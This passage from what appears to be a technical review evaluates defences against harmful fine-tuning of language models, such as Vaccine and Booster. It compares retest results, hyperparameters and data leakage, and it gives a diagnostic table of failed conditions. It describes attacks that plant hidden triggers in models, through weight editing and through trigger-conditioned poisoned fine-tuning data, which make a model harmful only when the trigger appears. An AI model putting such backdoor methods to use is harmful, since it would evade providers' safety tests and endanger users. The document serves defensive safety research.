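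The Targeted Vaccine study reports Vaccine's best result, but it shares an author with the original paper, so it isn't fully independent. In the other retests, the effect ranges from a gain of 8 points to a loss of nearly 10. Researchers who propose a rival method have little reason to tune Vaccine carefully, and ρ in particular needs tuning.

Larger batches may have unintentionally weakened Vaccine, which, as calculated earlier, divides its perturbation among the prompts in a batch. Huang and colleagues used batches of five, Nguyen and colleagues mostly 16, and Lu and colleagues 32. If the later groups kept ρ at 2, their perturbations per prompt match those of the original experiments at ρ = 1.1 and ρ = 0.8, respectively. In the original sweep, values up to 1 barely helped. But batch size can't explain all the results. Vaccine still gained 8 points in *Safety Anchor*, where the perturbations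 would have been smallest, and it did worst on Gemma-2, for which Nguyen and colleagues used smaller batches of ten.

The fine-tuning runs also differed, although both groups trained for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. LoRA multiplies its correction by $\alpha/r$, which was 16/16 = 1 for Lu and colleagues and 4/32 = 1/8 for Nguyen and colleagues. The same trained matrices would therefore change the weights eight times as much in *Safety Anchor*. Lu and colleagues also attached adapters to every linear layer, including the MLP modules, where Vaccine adds no perturbations. Both choices make it harder for the shift to stay inside the set that Vaccine trained against, and may partly explain why the scores in *Safety Anchor* are so high.

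Booster gives the most favourable evidence for alignment-stage training. In the retest by Nguyen and colleagues, it lowered the harmful score on all three models and slightly improved average task accuracy. On school mathematics with Llama-2-7B, the harmful score was 1.8% with Booster and 10.7% with ordinary alignment when 5% of the data were harmful. At 25% harmful data, the scores were 13.5% with Booster and 27.9% with ordinary alignment. Vaccine helped there only at the lower shares of harmful data. Its score was 3.5 points lower than ordinary alignment's at 5% but 1.5 points higher at 25%.

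Booster simulates a harmful step in the weights, so its success doesn't support a bound based on hidden representations. Its harmful score also rose with more epochs and higher learning rates. With 1,000 alignment prompts instead of 4,972, its average harmful score rose from 13.1% to 39.3%, which is worse than ordinary alignment with the full set. If a comparison doesn't fix the amount of alignment data, its results may therefore depend more on that amount than on the method.

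Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that in earlier work, some prompts appeared in more than one of the sets used for alignment, harmful fine-tuning and testing, so they built separate sets. If alignment prompts reappear in the test, a model that has memorized its safe answers looks safer than it is, and its score is weak evidence of how it handles new requests.

Li and colleagues tested Vaccine against an attack that writes a hidden trigger directly into the MLP weights of small models instead of fine-tuning them. Vaccine made the attack more successful in three of six cases and less successful in two. Its largest improvement cut the success rate from 40.0% to 9.5%, but accuracy on news classification fell from 32.3% to 12.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four categories. The identity that turns weight changes into added vectors also holds for edited weights. But the edits changed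 modules that Vaccine hadn't perturbed, and the attack was designed to flip a label, which the alignment loss doesn't measure.

A test on ordinary prompts can also miss harmful behavior that depends on a hidden trigger. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which harmful requests got harmful answers only if they contained a trigger. The Vaccine model's harmful score was 2.3% on harmful prompts without the trigger and 67.2% with it, about the same as the 65.7% after plain fine-tuning. The provider can't include the trigger in its test prompts because only the attacker knows it.

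### Matching symptoms to failed conditions

The guarantee holds only if the bound is a true upper bound, the shift caused by fine-tuning stays within the set of shifts trained against, the bound remains valid on new prompts, and the loss reflects safe behaviour. The measurements in the test can usually show which of these conditions failed, which a single harmful score can't.

| Symptom | Condition that failed |
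|---|---|
| A search with many steps finds vectors inside the ball whose average loss is above τ | Upper bound: τ was too low |
| The added vectors stay within ρ, but the fine-tuned model's loss on the same prompts is above τ | Upper bound: the real run found a perturbation that training missed |
| At some checkpoint, the added vectors are longer than ρ | Containment: the guarantee doesn't apply to that checkpoint |
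| The vectors are short enough, but fine-tuning added them at modules that training didn't perturb | Containment: the ambiguity set has the wrong shape |
| The loss is within the limit on the alignment prompts but above it on new ones | New prompts: the model memorized its safe answers, or new prompts shift differently |
| The model is safe on the test prompts but harmful when a hidden trigger is present | New prompts: the test sample didn't represent later use |
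| The loss on unseen prompts is low, but many answers to them are harmful | Safe behaviour: the loss is a poor measure of harm |
| The harmful score is high before fine-tuning and hardly changes | None of the conditions on fine-tuning: the alignment stage left the model unsafe |
| Harm rises at constant drift in a model without perturbation training | None: the robust bound was not tested |
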